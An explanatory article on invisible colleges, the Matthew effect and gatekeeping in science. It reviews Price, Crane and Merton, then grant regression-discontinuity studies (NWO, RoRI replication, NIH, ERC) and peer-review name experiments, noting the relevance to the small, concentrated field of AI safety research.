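# Invisible colleges, the Matthew effect and gatekeeping in small scientific fields

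## What are invisible colleges and the Matthew effect?

An invisible college is an informal network of productive researchers in one speciality who exchange work and news before and outside publication. The Matthew effect is the tendency for researchers who already have recognition and resources to receive more of them than their work alone would earn. Sociologists and historians of science in the United States developed both ideas in the 1960s. They matter most in small fields, where the leading researchers all know one another and it can be hard to tell how much a career reflects the researcher's work rather than their place in the network.

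AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its makers did not intend. Invisible colleges, the Matthew effect and gatekeeping are relevant to the field because it is young, a few philanthropists and AI companies pay for most of it, and the same people often review, hire, fund and befriend one another.

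### Price's hundred colleagues

The phrase "invisible college" comes from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, gave it its modern meaning in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), as the sociologist Robert Merton recounted in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988).

Price's argument rested mostly on his view that a scientist can keep up working relationships with roughly a hundred colleagues. In his account, quoted in Daryl Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), when a country had only about that many scientists, they could all belong to one body such as the Royal Society. As numbers grew, they split into specialist societies, and by the 1960s even the smallest branches had outgrown the limit. The most active scientists therefore formed unofficial groups of a manageable size.

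Price also described how such a group works, in a passage that Lee Harvey (2012) reproduces in his *Social Research Glossary*. Members send one another drafts and even drafts of drafts. They are invited to the same research centres and summer schools, where they work briefly with a few other members before moving on to the next. Within a few years, Price wrote, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". Members are more loyal to the group than to the universities that employ them.

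He mostly approved of the groups because they solved a communication problem and gave people standing without the need to publish more papers. But he also saw that membership brings strength and power, which make the group stronger still, and that fields or countries without such groups may fall behind.

In 1966 Price and Donald Beaver published *Collaboration in an Invisible College*, a paper on how the members of one such group collaborate. The second edition of Price's book later included it as a chapter without acknowledging Beaver as co-author. Eugene Garfield (2005) pointed out the omission in a note on the paper.

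### Crane's test

Part of Price's evidence came from citations, which cannot show whether two scientists know each other or have only read each other's papers. Price brought several young researchers, including the sociologist Diana Crane, together in his office at Yale to work on such questions. Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* that the first studies had to establish whether scientists in a research area formed social groups at all.

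In her 1969 article, Crane studied one research area, rural sociologists' work on how farming innovations spread. She set two conditions for saying that the area had a social organisation. People who had published in it should have more ties with one another than with outsiders, and its members should differ in how much they took part in its social life. A tie is a link between two researchers, such as co-authorship or a shared doctoral programme or employer. Crane sent the authors a questionnaire by post, asking whom they dealt with in several kinds of scientific relationship.

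She sorted them by how much they had published in the area and whether they still worked in it. The counts below come from *Diana Crane* (2011), a post on a science and society blog that summarizes the article.

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | more than 10 | yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | fewer than 4 | yes | 33 |
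| Defectors | 4 to 10 | no | 9 |
| Transients | fewer than 4 | no | 86 |

So well over half of the 147 were passing through, and about one in twenty had written more than ten papers.

To trace indirect links, Crane used a method devised by the sociologist James Coleman. It starts with a square table, A, which has a row and a column for every scientist. An entry is 1 if the scientist in the row named the scientist in the column, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives A², whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of people whom *i* named and who in turn named *j*. This is the number of two-step routes from *i* to *j*. A³ gives the number of three-step routes, and further multiplications eventually show which scientists are linked, directly or indirectly, including pairs who have never exchanged a letter.

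The result for the first condition was surprising, because respondents named people outside the area about as often as people inside it (51 to 49 per cent). The community was therefore not closed. But the outside contacts were scattered, and only one outsider received more than ten mentions. Inside the area, the choices were concentrated on the eight high producers, who had also written papers with many of the others and supervised theses. Most members did not know most other members, but a less productive scientist with a tie to even one of the eight was connected through that person to a large network of communication and influence.

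Crane's 1972 book, *Invisible Colleges*, added a very different speciality, the mathematics of finite groups (a branch of algebra that deals with symmetry). It covered 102 mathematicians and 221 rural sociologists. In both fields she saw clusters of collaborators, often around a leading figure, and the leading figures were in touch with each other. She used the term "invisible college" only for these connected leaders, the "network of productive scientists linking separate groups of collaborators".

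Crane also distinguished an invisible college from what she called a school. In Harvey's account of her view, a school gathers disciples around a leader whose ideas they do not criticise, and it may found its own journal to avoid hostile referees. Crane compared schools to religious sects and suggested the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner as a possible case. An invisible college keeps taking in ideas from elsewhere, though she thought it needed some closure because otherwise nobody would build on anybody else's results. This is probably the book's most useful distinction for a small field, because a college and a school can look alike in a list of who knows whom.

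Crane herself later called the data from the two cases "very limited" and the model "highly speculative". She had surveyed people at a single point in time and then built a theory of how fields grow and decline. She added that later studies had mostly supported her, though the pattern is not clear in every field surveyed since. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, whose review Chubin quotes, objected that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her growth data as well as the S-shaped curve her theory predicted, and that she said almost nothing about the content of the science. Chubin's own, more basic worry is that research areas have no natural boundaries, so investigators have to draw them. Wherever they do, a few persistent authors will look central and many occasional ones will look marginal, which makes it tempting to treat the centre as an elite and everyone else as unimportant.

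Crane measured communication and influence, but not who got jobs and grants. Her work therefore does not show that the same few people at the centre of a network control anything.

### Judges, patrons and colleagues

Control of that sort is called gatekeeping, which is formal or informal power over who is published, funded, hired or listened to. Its best-known formal version is peer review, in which an editor or funder asks other researchers in the field to assess a manuscript or grant application before making a decision. The informal versions are harder to see. For example, someone might draw up the list for a summer school, forward one draft and not another, or give a lukewarm answer when a department calls about a candidate.

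It helps to distinguish three roles. A judge assesses work or people, as a referee, an editor or a member of a hiring panel. A patron is a funder on whom a researcher or organisation depends and who would be hard to replace, so a chemist who can apply to five agencies has funders but no patron. A colleague is someone the researcher has a tie to.

In a large field, different people can fill these roles. An editor can find a competent referee who has never met the author, and conflict-of-interest rules can bar recent co-authors from judging one another. But if Price's description is literally true, and every leading expert in a field has worked with all the others, a rule against judging collaborators disqualifies them all. The field must then either let colleagues judge colleagues or bring in judges who know the subject less well. Neither choice is obviously corrupt. A colleague may know more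 about the work and may also want a friend to do well, and an outsider cannot tell from a favourable report which of these led to it.

Criticizing colleagues becomes harder when a field depends on a patron. A researcher who thinks a colleague's project is weak may hesitate to say so if that colleague advises the only foundation that funds the area. This can happen without any threat, which makes it hard to document.

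### What Merton claimed

The idea of the Matthew effect came from long interviews with American Nobel laureates about how they worked. Harriet Zuckerman conducted them in the early 1960s as a doctoral student at Columbia University. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia, drew on the interviews and on scientists' diaries, letters and biographies for a 1968 article in *Science*.

The Nobel laureates Zuckerman interviewed repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton quotes a physicist who said, "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit". Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that "unto every one that hath shall be given", while anyone who has not will lose even what they have.

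Showing that credit is unfair requires cases where the contributions are the same and only the reputations differ. Merton relied on two kinds. When a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, readers remember the famous name. When two scientists independently make the same discovery, the better-known one tends to get the recognition. One physicist experienced this from both sides, as others got the credit for things he had also worked out when he was unknown, and once famous, he suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton saw a rough justice in this, but only scientists who eventually become famous benefit from it.

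In 1988 Merton added a neater example. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby wrote two papers together, published them back to back and swapped the order of their names. Lewontin was then much better known among population geneticists. The paper with his name first drew about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby's first drew about 310. The two men attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. They may be right, but the paper with Hubby first described a method, while the other reported the results of applying it to natural populations, and readers may have had more use for the results.

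Merton thought the interviews persuasive because the laureates were testifying against their own interest. That is a fair point, but the interviews are still testimony. They show that prominent scientists believed in the effect and don't measure how large it was.

*The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) asks why scientists go on giving out credit this way if everyone agrees that it goes to the wrong people. Merton's article had already given one answer, that there is far too much to read. He cited an estimate that any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. A known name helps scientists decide quickly what deserves attention, so favouring known names may get a good result noticed sooner, even as it denies a junior author credit. A laureate told Zuckerman that a student's paper might go unread without the laureate's name on it, but that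 adding the name left the student with too little credit.

The habit does harm when people rely on the author's name instead of reading the work. Merton retold the story of a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, which reached a committee of the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton admitted that "next to nothing" was known about the habits of editors, referees and "other gatekeepers of science". Researchers later ran experiments that hid or changed authors' names.

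The Matthew effect as described so far concerns credit for past work. Merton ended his article by discussing resources for future work. He used the term cumulative advantage for the general process in which an early lead raises the chance of later gains, so that gaps widen. Recognition brings better laboratories and students, which lead to more results and more recognition. Six American universities awarded 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but had trained 69 per cent of the doctorate-holders who later won Nobel prizes.

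Too much credit doesn't make a famous scientist's work better than her rival's, but resources such as a better laboratory may improve her later work, and a fair judge would then prefer it. As a result, every decision in a field can look deserved even when cumulative advantage has shaped the outcome.

When Merton reprinted the article in 1973, he conceded that he had used Zuckerman's material so heavily that it should have appeared under both their names. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, the historian Margaret Rossiter (1993) took up the neglected second half of the verse, about those who have little to begin with. She proposed the name "Matilda effect", after the suffragist Matilda J. Gage, for the failure to credit women scientists for their work.

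### Telling talent from advantage

Success in science is very unequal. According to figures that Merton collected, 5 or 6 per cent of the scientists who publish at all write about half the papers in their discipline. This inequality does not prove cumulative advantage, because if some people are much better at research than others, they will succeed early, succeed again later and end up far ahead without any help from their first success.

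Luck and cumulative advantage can make a field unequal even when its researchers are equally able. The urn field is a simple model of this. Each researcher starts with an urn containing one white ball and one black ball. Every year the researcher draws a ball, wins a grant if it is white, and returns it to the urn with another of the same colour. Someone who wins in the first year therefore has a 2/3 chance of winning in the second, while someone who loses has a 1/3 chance.

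In the talent field, by contrast, winning a grant does not affect a researcher's later chances. Each researcher has a fixed yearly chance *p* of winning, which reflects ability, and all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally common. Half of the researchers win in year one. Among the winners, the share who win again in year two is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*, or (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Among the losers, the share who win in year two is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*, or (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

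These numbers are the same as in the urn field, and the two fields continue to match after year two. In both, the probability of any particular career with *k* wins in *n* years is *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, so someone with complete records of every grant awarded could not tell which field they came from.

Giving grants to some new researchers chosen at random would tell the two fields apart. In the urn field, each recipient would gain a white ball, and their chance the next year would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. In the talent field, it would stay at 1/2.

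Most of the early evidence came from records, without any such interference, and some of it was ingenious. Stephen Cole compared physics papers of roughly equal quality and found that those by authors with bigger reputations picked up citations faster in their first year. He measured quality by later citations, however, which reputation may also attract. (If it does, the famous authors' papers were really somewhat weaker than the ones he matched them with, and he will have understated the effect.)

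Paul Allison and John Stewart studied about two thousand American scientists and found that inequality in both recent papers and citations was greater among those further into their careers. Fixed talent alone would not predict that. But scientists who publish little tend to leave research, so the older groups contain a different mix of people. This is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who stays. When Allison and two other colleagues followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, inequality in publications grew with age but inequality in citations did not. Even the citation result is weak evidence either way, because in the urn field the spread of wins over any five-year period doesn't grow either.

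The same ambiguity applies to people who start slowly. In a sample of 120 university physicists, Jonathan and Stephen Cole found thirty who had published little soon after their doctorates, and only five of them ever became highly productive. The other twenty-five may have lacked ability, or early judgements of them may have been self-fulfilling, sending them to places with poor equipment and dull colleagues, as Merton suspected had happened to many such people.

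Advantage does not accumulate without limit. Merton reports in his two articles that ten institutions received 38 per cent of federal support in 1962 and that ten universities received 28 per cent of federal money for academic research in 1981. The two figures may not cover the same funding, but they give little sign that the richest institutions were taking a growing share.

Research careers are not assigned at random, so investigators have looked for situations that come close to random assignment. Merton described one in 1968, though he did not use it for this purpose. The French Academy has forty seats, and he wrote of the "41st chair", occupied by people who were as good as the members but for whom there was no room. When the number of places is fixed, the last person admitted and the first person excluded may differ very little. The same is true of grants, because a funder ranks the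 applications and draws a line where the money runs out. Comparing the later careers of applicants just above and just below that line comes much closer to random assignment than counting papers or prizes does.

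## Does winning an early grant cause later success?

Several teams have compared researchers who narrowly won a grant early in their careers with researchers who narrowly missed one. Most find that winning raises the chance of later funding, though the estimates range from about 2 to 16 percentage points. Near the funding line, winning seems to have little effect on how much researchers publish or how often others cite them.

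### The near-threshold comparison

This method, also called regression discontinuity, compares the later careers of applicants who narrowly won funding with those of applicants who narrowly missed it. Researchers rank the applicants in each competition by the panel's scores and number them by their distance from the funding line, so that +1 is the lowest-ranked winner and −1 is the highest-ranked loser. Because only a few applicants in any competition are close to the line, they pool many competitions.

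If *Y* is a later outcome, such as grant money over the next eight years, *X* is an applicant's score and *c* is the score at the line, the estimated effect of the grant is

lim(*x*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − lim(*x*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *X* = *x*].

The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the funding line from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. Better applicants tend to do better later, so the average should rise gradually with the score. Talent alone would not explain a sudden jump at the line.

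This works only if everything else that affects careers changes smoothly at the line. The assumption fails if applicants can push their own scores just over the line, or if a panel member who likes someone at −1 gets them moved to +1. The second is a real worry in a small field, where panel members may know the applicants. Investigators can check the assumption by testing whether the two groups had similar records before the decision, whether suspiciously many applicants sit just above the line, and whether outcomes also jump at ranks where no line exists.

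The assumption is easier to believe because panels cannot rank applications finely. In one of several studies reviewed in Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), Graves and colleagues repeatedly resampled reviewers' scores for 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 per cent would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and only 9 per cent of all the applications won every time. Whether a borderline applicant wins funding is therefore largely luck.

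Some funders don't always follow their own rankings, so scoring above the cutoff raises the chance of a grant but doesn't guarantee one. Researchers then use a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the probability of funding. If scoring above the cutoff raises the chance of a grant from 20 to 80 per cent and later success by 6 points, the estimated effect of the grant is 6/0.6 = 10 points.

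In either version, the result applies to applicants near the funding cutoff. The strongest applicants may gain less from a grant than borderline ones because they would have found money elsewhere, or they may gain more because they can do more with it.

### The Dutch grants

The Netherlands suits the method unusually well because its main source of money for young scientists, a scheme run by the national research council NWO, funds strictly by score. The scheme starts with the Veni grant for recent PhDs, worth €250,000, followed by the mid-career Vidi, worth up to €800,000, and the larger Vici. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each Veni competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

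Of the applicants who narrowly won a Veni, 26 per cent later won a Vidi, against 10 per cent of those who narrowly missed. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, as one would expect if the grant rather than ability caused the jump. Bol and colleagues also added up the money from Vidi and Vici grants and two European schemes, excluding the Veni itself. The narrow winners were €40,000 ahead after four years and about €180,000 ahead after eight. By 2018, 28 per cent of them were full professors, against 19 per cent of those who narrowly missed.

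The €180,000 gap equals 40 per cent of the difference in later funding between the best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants. Bol and colleagues take this as a sign that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in funding inequality. "Dominant" is too strong a word for 40 per cent, particularly as the calculation applies an estimate made at the funding cutoff to applicants of every rank.

Winning a Veni did not visibly improve the winners' research. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, rose smoothly with applicants' rank both before and after the competition, with no jump at the funding cutoff. Later panels were therefore probably not rewarding better-cited work that the Veni had funded. Bol and colleagues allow that the panels may have been impressed by the Veni itself, and that winners may have used the time it gave them to write better proposals.

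They also found that 59 per cent of those who narrowly won the early grant applied for a Vidi, but only 40 per cent of those who narrowly missed it did. They had not expected this from Merton's account of recognition. The missing applicants had stayed in academia and in the country but had stopped applying.

### How much do the extra applications explain?

Among those who applied, 44 per cent of the just funded (26/59) and 25 per cent of the just unfunded (10/40) won a Vidi. If the just unfunded had applied as often as the just funded but still succeeded at their own rate, about 15 per cent of them (59% × 25%) would have won one instead of 10 per cent. More applications alone would therefore explain about 5 points of the 16-point gap between the groups.

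If they had kept applying at the lower rate but succeeded as often as applicants who narrowly won funding, 40% × 44%, or about 18 per cent, would have won. The difference in success rates therefore accounts for roughly 8 points of the gap. The last 3 or 4 points come from the two differences combined, since an extra application is worth more when it has a better chance.

The difference between 44 and 25 per cent may reflect who chose to apply for a Vidi, as well as any favour panels show to previous winners. The near-threshold comparison makes the two full groups alike, but not necessarily the people in each who went on to apply. Those who applied after a rejection may differ from those who applied after a win.

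A rough calculation with 100 people on each side of the line shows how much this matters, assuming that anyone who would apply after losing would also apply after winning. The 59 applicants among the just funded then consist of 40 who would have applied anyway and 19 whom the Veni encouraged. Together they won 26 grants. If the encouraged 19 won none of these, winning a Veni raised a committed applicant's chance of success from 25 per cent to 65 per cent. If all 19 won, the committed 40 took the other 7 grants, and winning a Veni lowered their chance from 25 per cent to 17.5 per cent.

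Both extremes are far-fetched. If the Veni made no difference to committed applicants, 16 of the 19 encouraged ones must have won, which is hard to believe of people who would not otherwise have entered. So something besides the number of applicants probably helped the Dutch winners, but we can't tell how much from the figures. The figures are also counts of people, not applications, so some of the apparent help may come from applying more than once.

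### A replication with six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes, run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. They did the study through the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), a London body that works with funders to study how they operate. The journal *eLife* published it with the referees' reports.

Among all applicants, 26 per cent of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not win early. Most of the funders have no hard cut-off, so Traag and colleagues estimated each cut-off and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. In this group, 20 per cent of early winners and 18 per cent of the others won later funding. Winning itself therefore seems to account for only 2 or 3 points of the 11-point gap, and their analysis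 leaves a roughly 9 per cent probability that it did not help at all.

To study applicants further from the funding line, they fitted a statistical model in which each applicant has an unobserved "quality" that affects review scores, citations and the decision to apply. In the model, a typical applicant has a 36 per cent chance of having applied again five years after a win, compared with 29 per cent after a loss. Winning did not lead to better review scores. Scores may have fallen slightly, but that result changed with the model's assumptions. This evidence is weaker than the comparison at the funding line, because the model infers quality from citations and review scores and could miss other things panels care about.

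RoRI's public summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, concludes that previous winners benefit mainly because they apply more often, not because reviewers favour them. It also reports evidence of the effect across all the funders, which makes the results sound more uniform than they are. The table gives the share of applicants near the funding cutoff who won later funding. The Dutch row comes from Bol and colleagues and the others from Traag and colleagues.

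| Funder | Just funded | Just unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| NWO, Netherlands (Veni to Vidi) | 26% | 10% |
| All six funders in the replication | 20% | 18% |
| FNR, Luxembourg | 46% | 14% |
| FWF, Austria | 19% | 15% |
| CIHR, Canada (health research) | 38% | 50% |

In the replication, only Luxembourg's difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. At Canada's health research agency, applicants who narrowly missed funding did better than those who narrowly won it. Among all Austrian applicants, not only those near the funding line, early losers also won later funding more often than early winners (23 per cent compared with 16 per cent). A referee of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* pointed out that nobody had explained this.

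The data also cover applications to only one funder. Someone who is rejected in Vienna and then wins a grant in Munich appears to have stopped applying, so the study may overstate how many rejected researchers give up.

*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates grant funding in three artificial research worlds, where AI agents play the researchers and everyone near the funding cutoff applies again, even after a rejection. Agents just above the cutoff gained no detectable advantage in later funding over those just below it. This fits the idea that early winners get more later funding because rejected applicants are less likely to reapply. But the reviewers were simulated, and the margin of error (from 14.5 resource units less to 11.5 more) leaves room for an advantage too small to detect.

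### Can rejection make researchers better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant but persisted later did better than those who narrowly won one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early winners accumulate advantages. The study compared 561 just funded and 623 just unfunded scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for R01 grants, the main project grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 was worth $1.3 million over five years on average.

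Narrowly missing a grant added about 12.6 percentage points to the chance that a scientist would disappear from the NIH system over the next ten years, neither applying for its grants nor receiving them. Among those who stayed, scientists who had narrowly missed a grant published as many papers as those who had narrowly won one, and their papers were better cited. Over the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, against 13.3 per cent for the narrow winners. They received $0.29 million less from the NIH in those five years, but this gap disappeared in the next five.

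Wang and colleagues called this an early-career setback effect and suggested that scientists learn from failure or become more determined. Selection could also explain it. If rejection pushes out weaker scientists, those who remain will do better on average, even if rejection improved none of them.

They tested this in two ways. First, they compared the applicants in the two groups who had not dropped out, and found that they had looked similar before applying, which suggested that any selection was modest. Second, they removed the just-funded applicants with the fewest hits and the most papers until the two groups' dropout rates were equal. The just-unfunded group still did better.

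Traag and colleagues argue that this correction can fail. In a hypothetical example, 100 scientists narrowly win a grant and 100 narrowly miss one. In each group, 40 go on to write well-cited papers and 60 do not, so rejection has no effect on anyone's work. Half of the winners stay in the system regardless of citations, 20 of them well cited and 30 not. Those who missed the grant mostly stay only if their papers do well, so 32 of the well-cited scientists stay and 8 of the others. Among those who stay, 40 per cent of the winners are well cited, compared with 80 per cent of those who missed. Removing ten less-cited winners leaves 40 people in each group, but raises the well-cited share of winners only to 50 per cent.

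The correction would be safe if everyone who stays after a rejection would also have stayed after a win. That isn't true in the example, where more well-cited scientists stay after losing (32) than after winning (20). Such a difference is plausible over a few years, since a scientist with a new grant has less need to apply for another. It is less plausible over the ten years that Wang and colleagues covered, because a five-year grant would have run out by then.

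The stronger argument for a selection effect comes from including applicants who never reapplied. Traag and colleagues also found that, among reapplicants near the funding line, those who had just missed funding had written better-cited papers in the meantime, at 6.35 times the average for their field and year, against 3.90 for those who had just won it. But when they included people who never reapplied, the two groups' citations after the first application were about the same. The difference among reapplicants also vanished when they looked ten years ahead instead of five, and one referee noted that a single funder, Austria's, seemed to produce it. The Dutch study, which also included people who never reapplied, found no jump in citations in either direction.

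None of this reanalyses the NIH data, so it doesn't directly refute the American result, but a selection effect still seems the more likely explanation. The finding that a near miss drives people out is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing only those who stayed.

### Evidence from the NIH and the European Research Council

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren had used NIH records in this way before Wang and colleagues, comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants in 2011. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) summarises Jacob and Lefgren's result as a higher chance of future funding but no significant effect on publications or citations over five years. One explanation was that rejected scientists found other money and continued their research.

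Ghirelli and colleagues found something similar at the European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across Europe and has a reputation for picking the best. They followed people who applied between 2007 and 2013 for up to nine years. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, winning had no significant effect on the number of papers they published or on the papers' influence, except among younger physicists. Winners acknowledged more European Union grants in their papers, even allowing for the ERC grant itself. But they did not acknowledge more funders in total, so the unsuccessful applicants had apparently made up the difference with money from national, regional or university sources.

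The funding measure is crude, because it counts the funds named in a paper and not the amounts, and a co-author may have brought the money. The comparison group is also flawed, because it leaves out anyone who lost one year but won an ERC grant later, and counts them only as winners. This inflates the winners' lead in European money. It probably also makes the losers look like weaker researchers than they were. The winners still did not outperform them, which makes the finding on productivity more convincing.

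Grants may have a different effect on applicants who were not close to the funding cutoff. Ghirelli and colleagues compared changes over time among a wider set of applicants and found that grants seemed to raise output in fields such as chemistry and medicine, mainly for the top-ranked winners. Their comparison assumes that winners' and losers' output would have changed by the same amount without the grants, which is doubtful when panels look for people who are about to do outstanding work.

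### Why is the Dutch estimate so much larger?

Differences in method don't seem to explain why winning adds 16 points in the Netherlands but only 2 or 3 in the replication. The replication had no hard cut-off, so panels could move stronger applicants above the funding line, which would make winning look more valuable. It also compared five applicants on each side of the line instead of two, which should have the same effect.

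A better explanation is how much researchers depend on a single funder. Young Dutch scientists get most of their grants from one scheme with successive levels, and winning a Veni marks them as suited to the next level. Luxembourg, where the gap is even wider, also has one main research funder, which Traag and colleagues mention tends to encourage grantees to apply again. Applicants rejected by the ERC, by contrast, could seek funding elsewhere.

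Studies from places with little other funding also found benefits from grants, though they measured research output and not later grants. Ghirelli and colleagues describe work by Ina Ganguli on a grant programme for scientists in the former Soviet Union, when there was hardly any other money. The grants led to about two extra publications per scientist within three years and kept people in science. A study of Chile's main research fund also found about two extra papers per grant, but no gain in citations per paper.

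Austria's science fund is also the country's main research funder, but winning an early grant there adds only about 4 points. Canada's health agency offers bridge grants to applicants who ranked highly but missed out, and Traag and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason early winners gain less there.

Chance may also play a part, since striking first results often shrink when someone repeats the study. Sixteen points is probably near the top of the range. In a field with one funder, the Dutch and Luxembourg figures may still be better guides than the average of the six funders, but Austria is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

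### Feedback and lotteries

If discouragement causes part of the gap, funders could try telling people how narrowly they lost. Bol and colleagues proposed this as a measure that costs nothing. Vincent Traag suggested the same in Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study*, adding that funders could also fund a period of bridge support. An NIH working group had already recommended in 2017 that more first-time applicants resubmit proposals that a panel had discussed but not funded, according to *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* (2021).

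How much feedback could achieve depends on which explanation of the gap is right. If it got applicants who narrowly missed funding to apply as often as those who narrowly won it, the 16-point gap in the Dutch data would shrink by about 5 points, assuming their success rate stayed at 25 per cent. If the replication is right that reviewers do not favour earlier winners, feedback could close nearly all of a much smaller gap. The number of grants would not increase in either case, so the extra applicants would win some at the expense of others, and everybody would spend more time writing and reviewing proposals. None of these studies tested whether feedback makes unsuccessful applicants more likely to apply again.

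In a partial lottery, reviewers first screen out weak proposals, and the funder then draws lots among some or all of the rest. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have used versions of this, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured it by roughly two to one in a survey that Haining Wang cites.

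The main objection to drawing lots among all proposals above a minimum standard is that a clearly better proposal can lose to a worse one. Haining Wang's own data support this objection. He took 10,625 papers that a large machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had more room. The papers with the highest average review scores later drew more citations than papers picked at random from all those rejected. Reviewers' scores therefore seem to carry some information, at least about citations, and a lottery over too wide a range of scores ignores it.

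A lottery limited to applications near the funding line would lose less. One NIH institute used extra government money to fund 165 grants that ranked below its usual line. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the line. A team working with Swiss data has proposed drawing lots only among applications whose ranking is too uncertain to trust.

Awarding grants by lottery would not abolish cumulative advantage, because the winners would still have money and time that the losers lack. If people knew that chance had decided, a lottery might weaken the part of the advantage that comes from reputation, because later panels would have little reason to be impressed by a win and losers would have less reason to take the result as a verdict on their work. A lottery would also assign grants at random among everyone in the draw, so researchers could measure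 a grant's effect without assuming that applicants on either side of a funding cutoff are alike.

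## Do reviewers favour eminent authors and people close to them?

Most experiments have found that reviewers judge the same work more kindly when it carries a famous author's name. In the most striking one, a Nobel laureate's name cut the share of reviewers recommending rejection by more than half. Reviewers also tend to favour people close to them in the co-authorship network. That effect looks smaller, and some of it probably comes from shared scientific views rather than friendship.

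### One manuscript, two names

Merton's evidence that famous scientists get extra credit was mostly testimony. More than fifty years later, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Because they had written the paper together, the journal could truthfully name either man as the corresponding author. It invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which was not online, so nobody could look up who had written it.

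The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so a name could not have influenced their decision to review. After agreeing, each received one of three versions of the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with the anonymous version, and Inoua's raised it by 17. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper better marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables, which were the same for all reviewers, were appropriate.

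Huber and colleagues suggest that this is a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author improves reviewers' opinion of the work. Friendship is an unlikely explanation because few of the reviewers would have known Smith personally. Their reports were also anonymous, so they could not expect him to return the favour.

The experiment used only one paper and one exceptionally famous author. Nearly half of the reviewers wanted to reject the anonymous version, so their opinions could easily change. A name would probably matter less for a paper that was plainly excellent or bad. Reviewers may also have inferred different backgrounds from the two names, in which case some of the penalty for Inoua had nothing to do with fame.

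Two further groups of researchers saw Smith's or Inoua's name in the invitation to review, as they would at many journals. Of those who replied, 39 per cent agreed to review Smith's paper, 31 per cent an anonymous one and 29 per cent Inoua's. Those who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's judged it more leniently than those who learned his name only from the manuscript. With this self-selection included, Inoua did not do significantly worse than under anonymous review, while Smith still did much better. In ordinary reviewing, newcomers may therefore lose out mainly because they compete for space with eminent authors whose names earn them better reviews.

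### An experiment on ordinary submissions

In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two pools and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each pool.

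Famous here means having at least three earlier papers at the conference and a hundred papers overall, a much lower bar than a Nobel prize. For papers of similar measured quality, the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author at a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it had one at a top technology company. These effects would raise a 30 per cent chance of a recommendation to accept to about 41, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. A similar calculation puts the odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject at about 3.2 times as high with Smith's name as with no name.

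The conference estimates may be somewhat too high. Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the scores of its two double-blind reviewers, which agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). If famous authors write better papers, a measure this noisy will miss part of the difference, and the missed part will appear as an effect of fame.

The two pools also differed in how they bid, before reviewing, for the papers they wanted to read. Single-blind reviewers, who could see authors' names, bid for about a fifth fewer papers, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Some of them may have liked a famous author's paper because they had sought it out.

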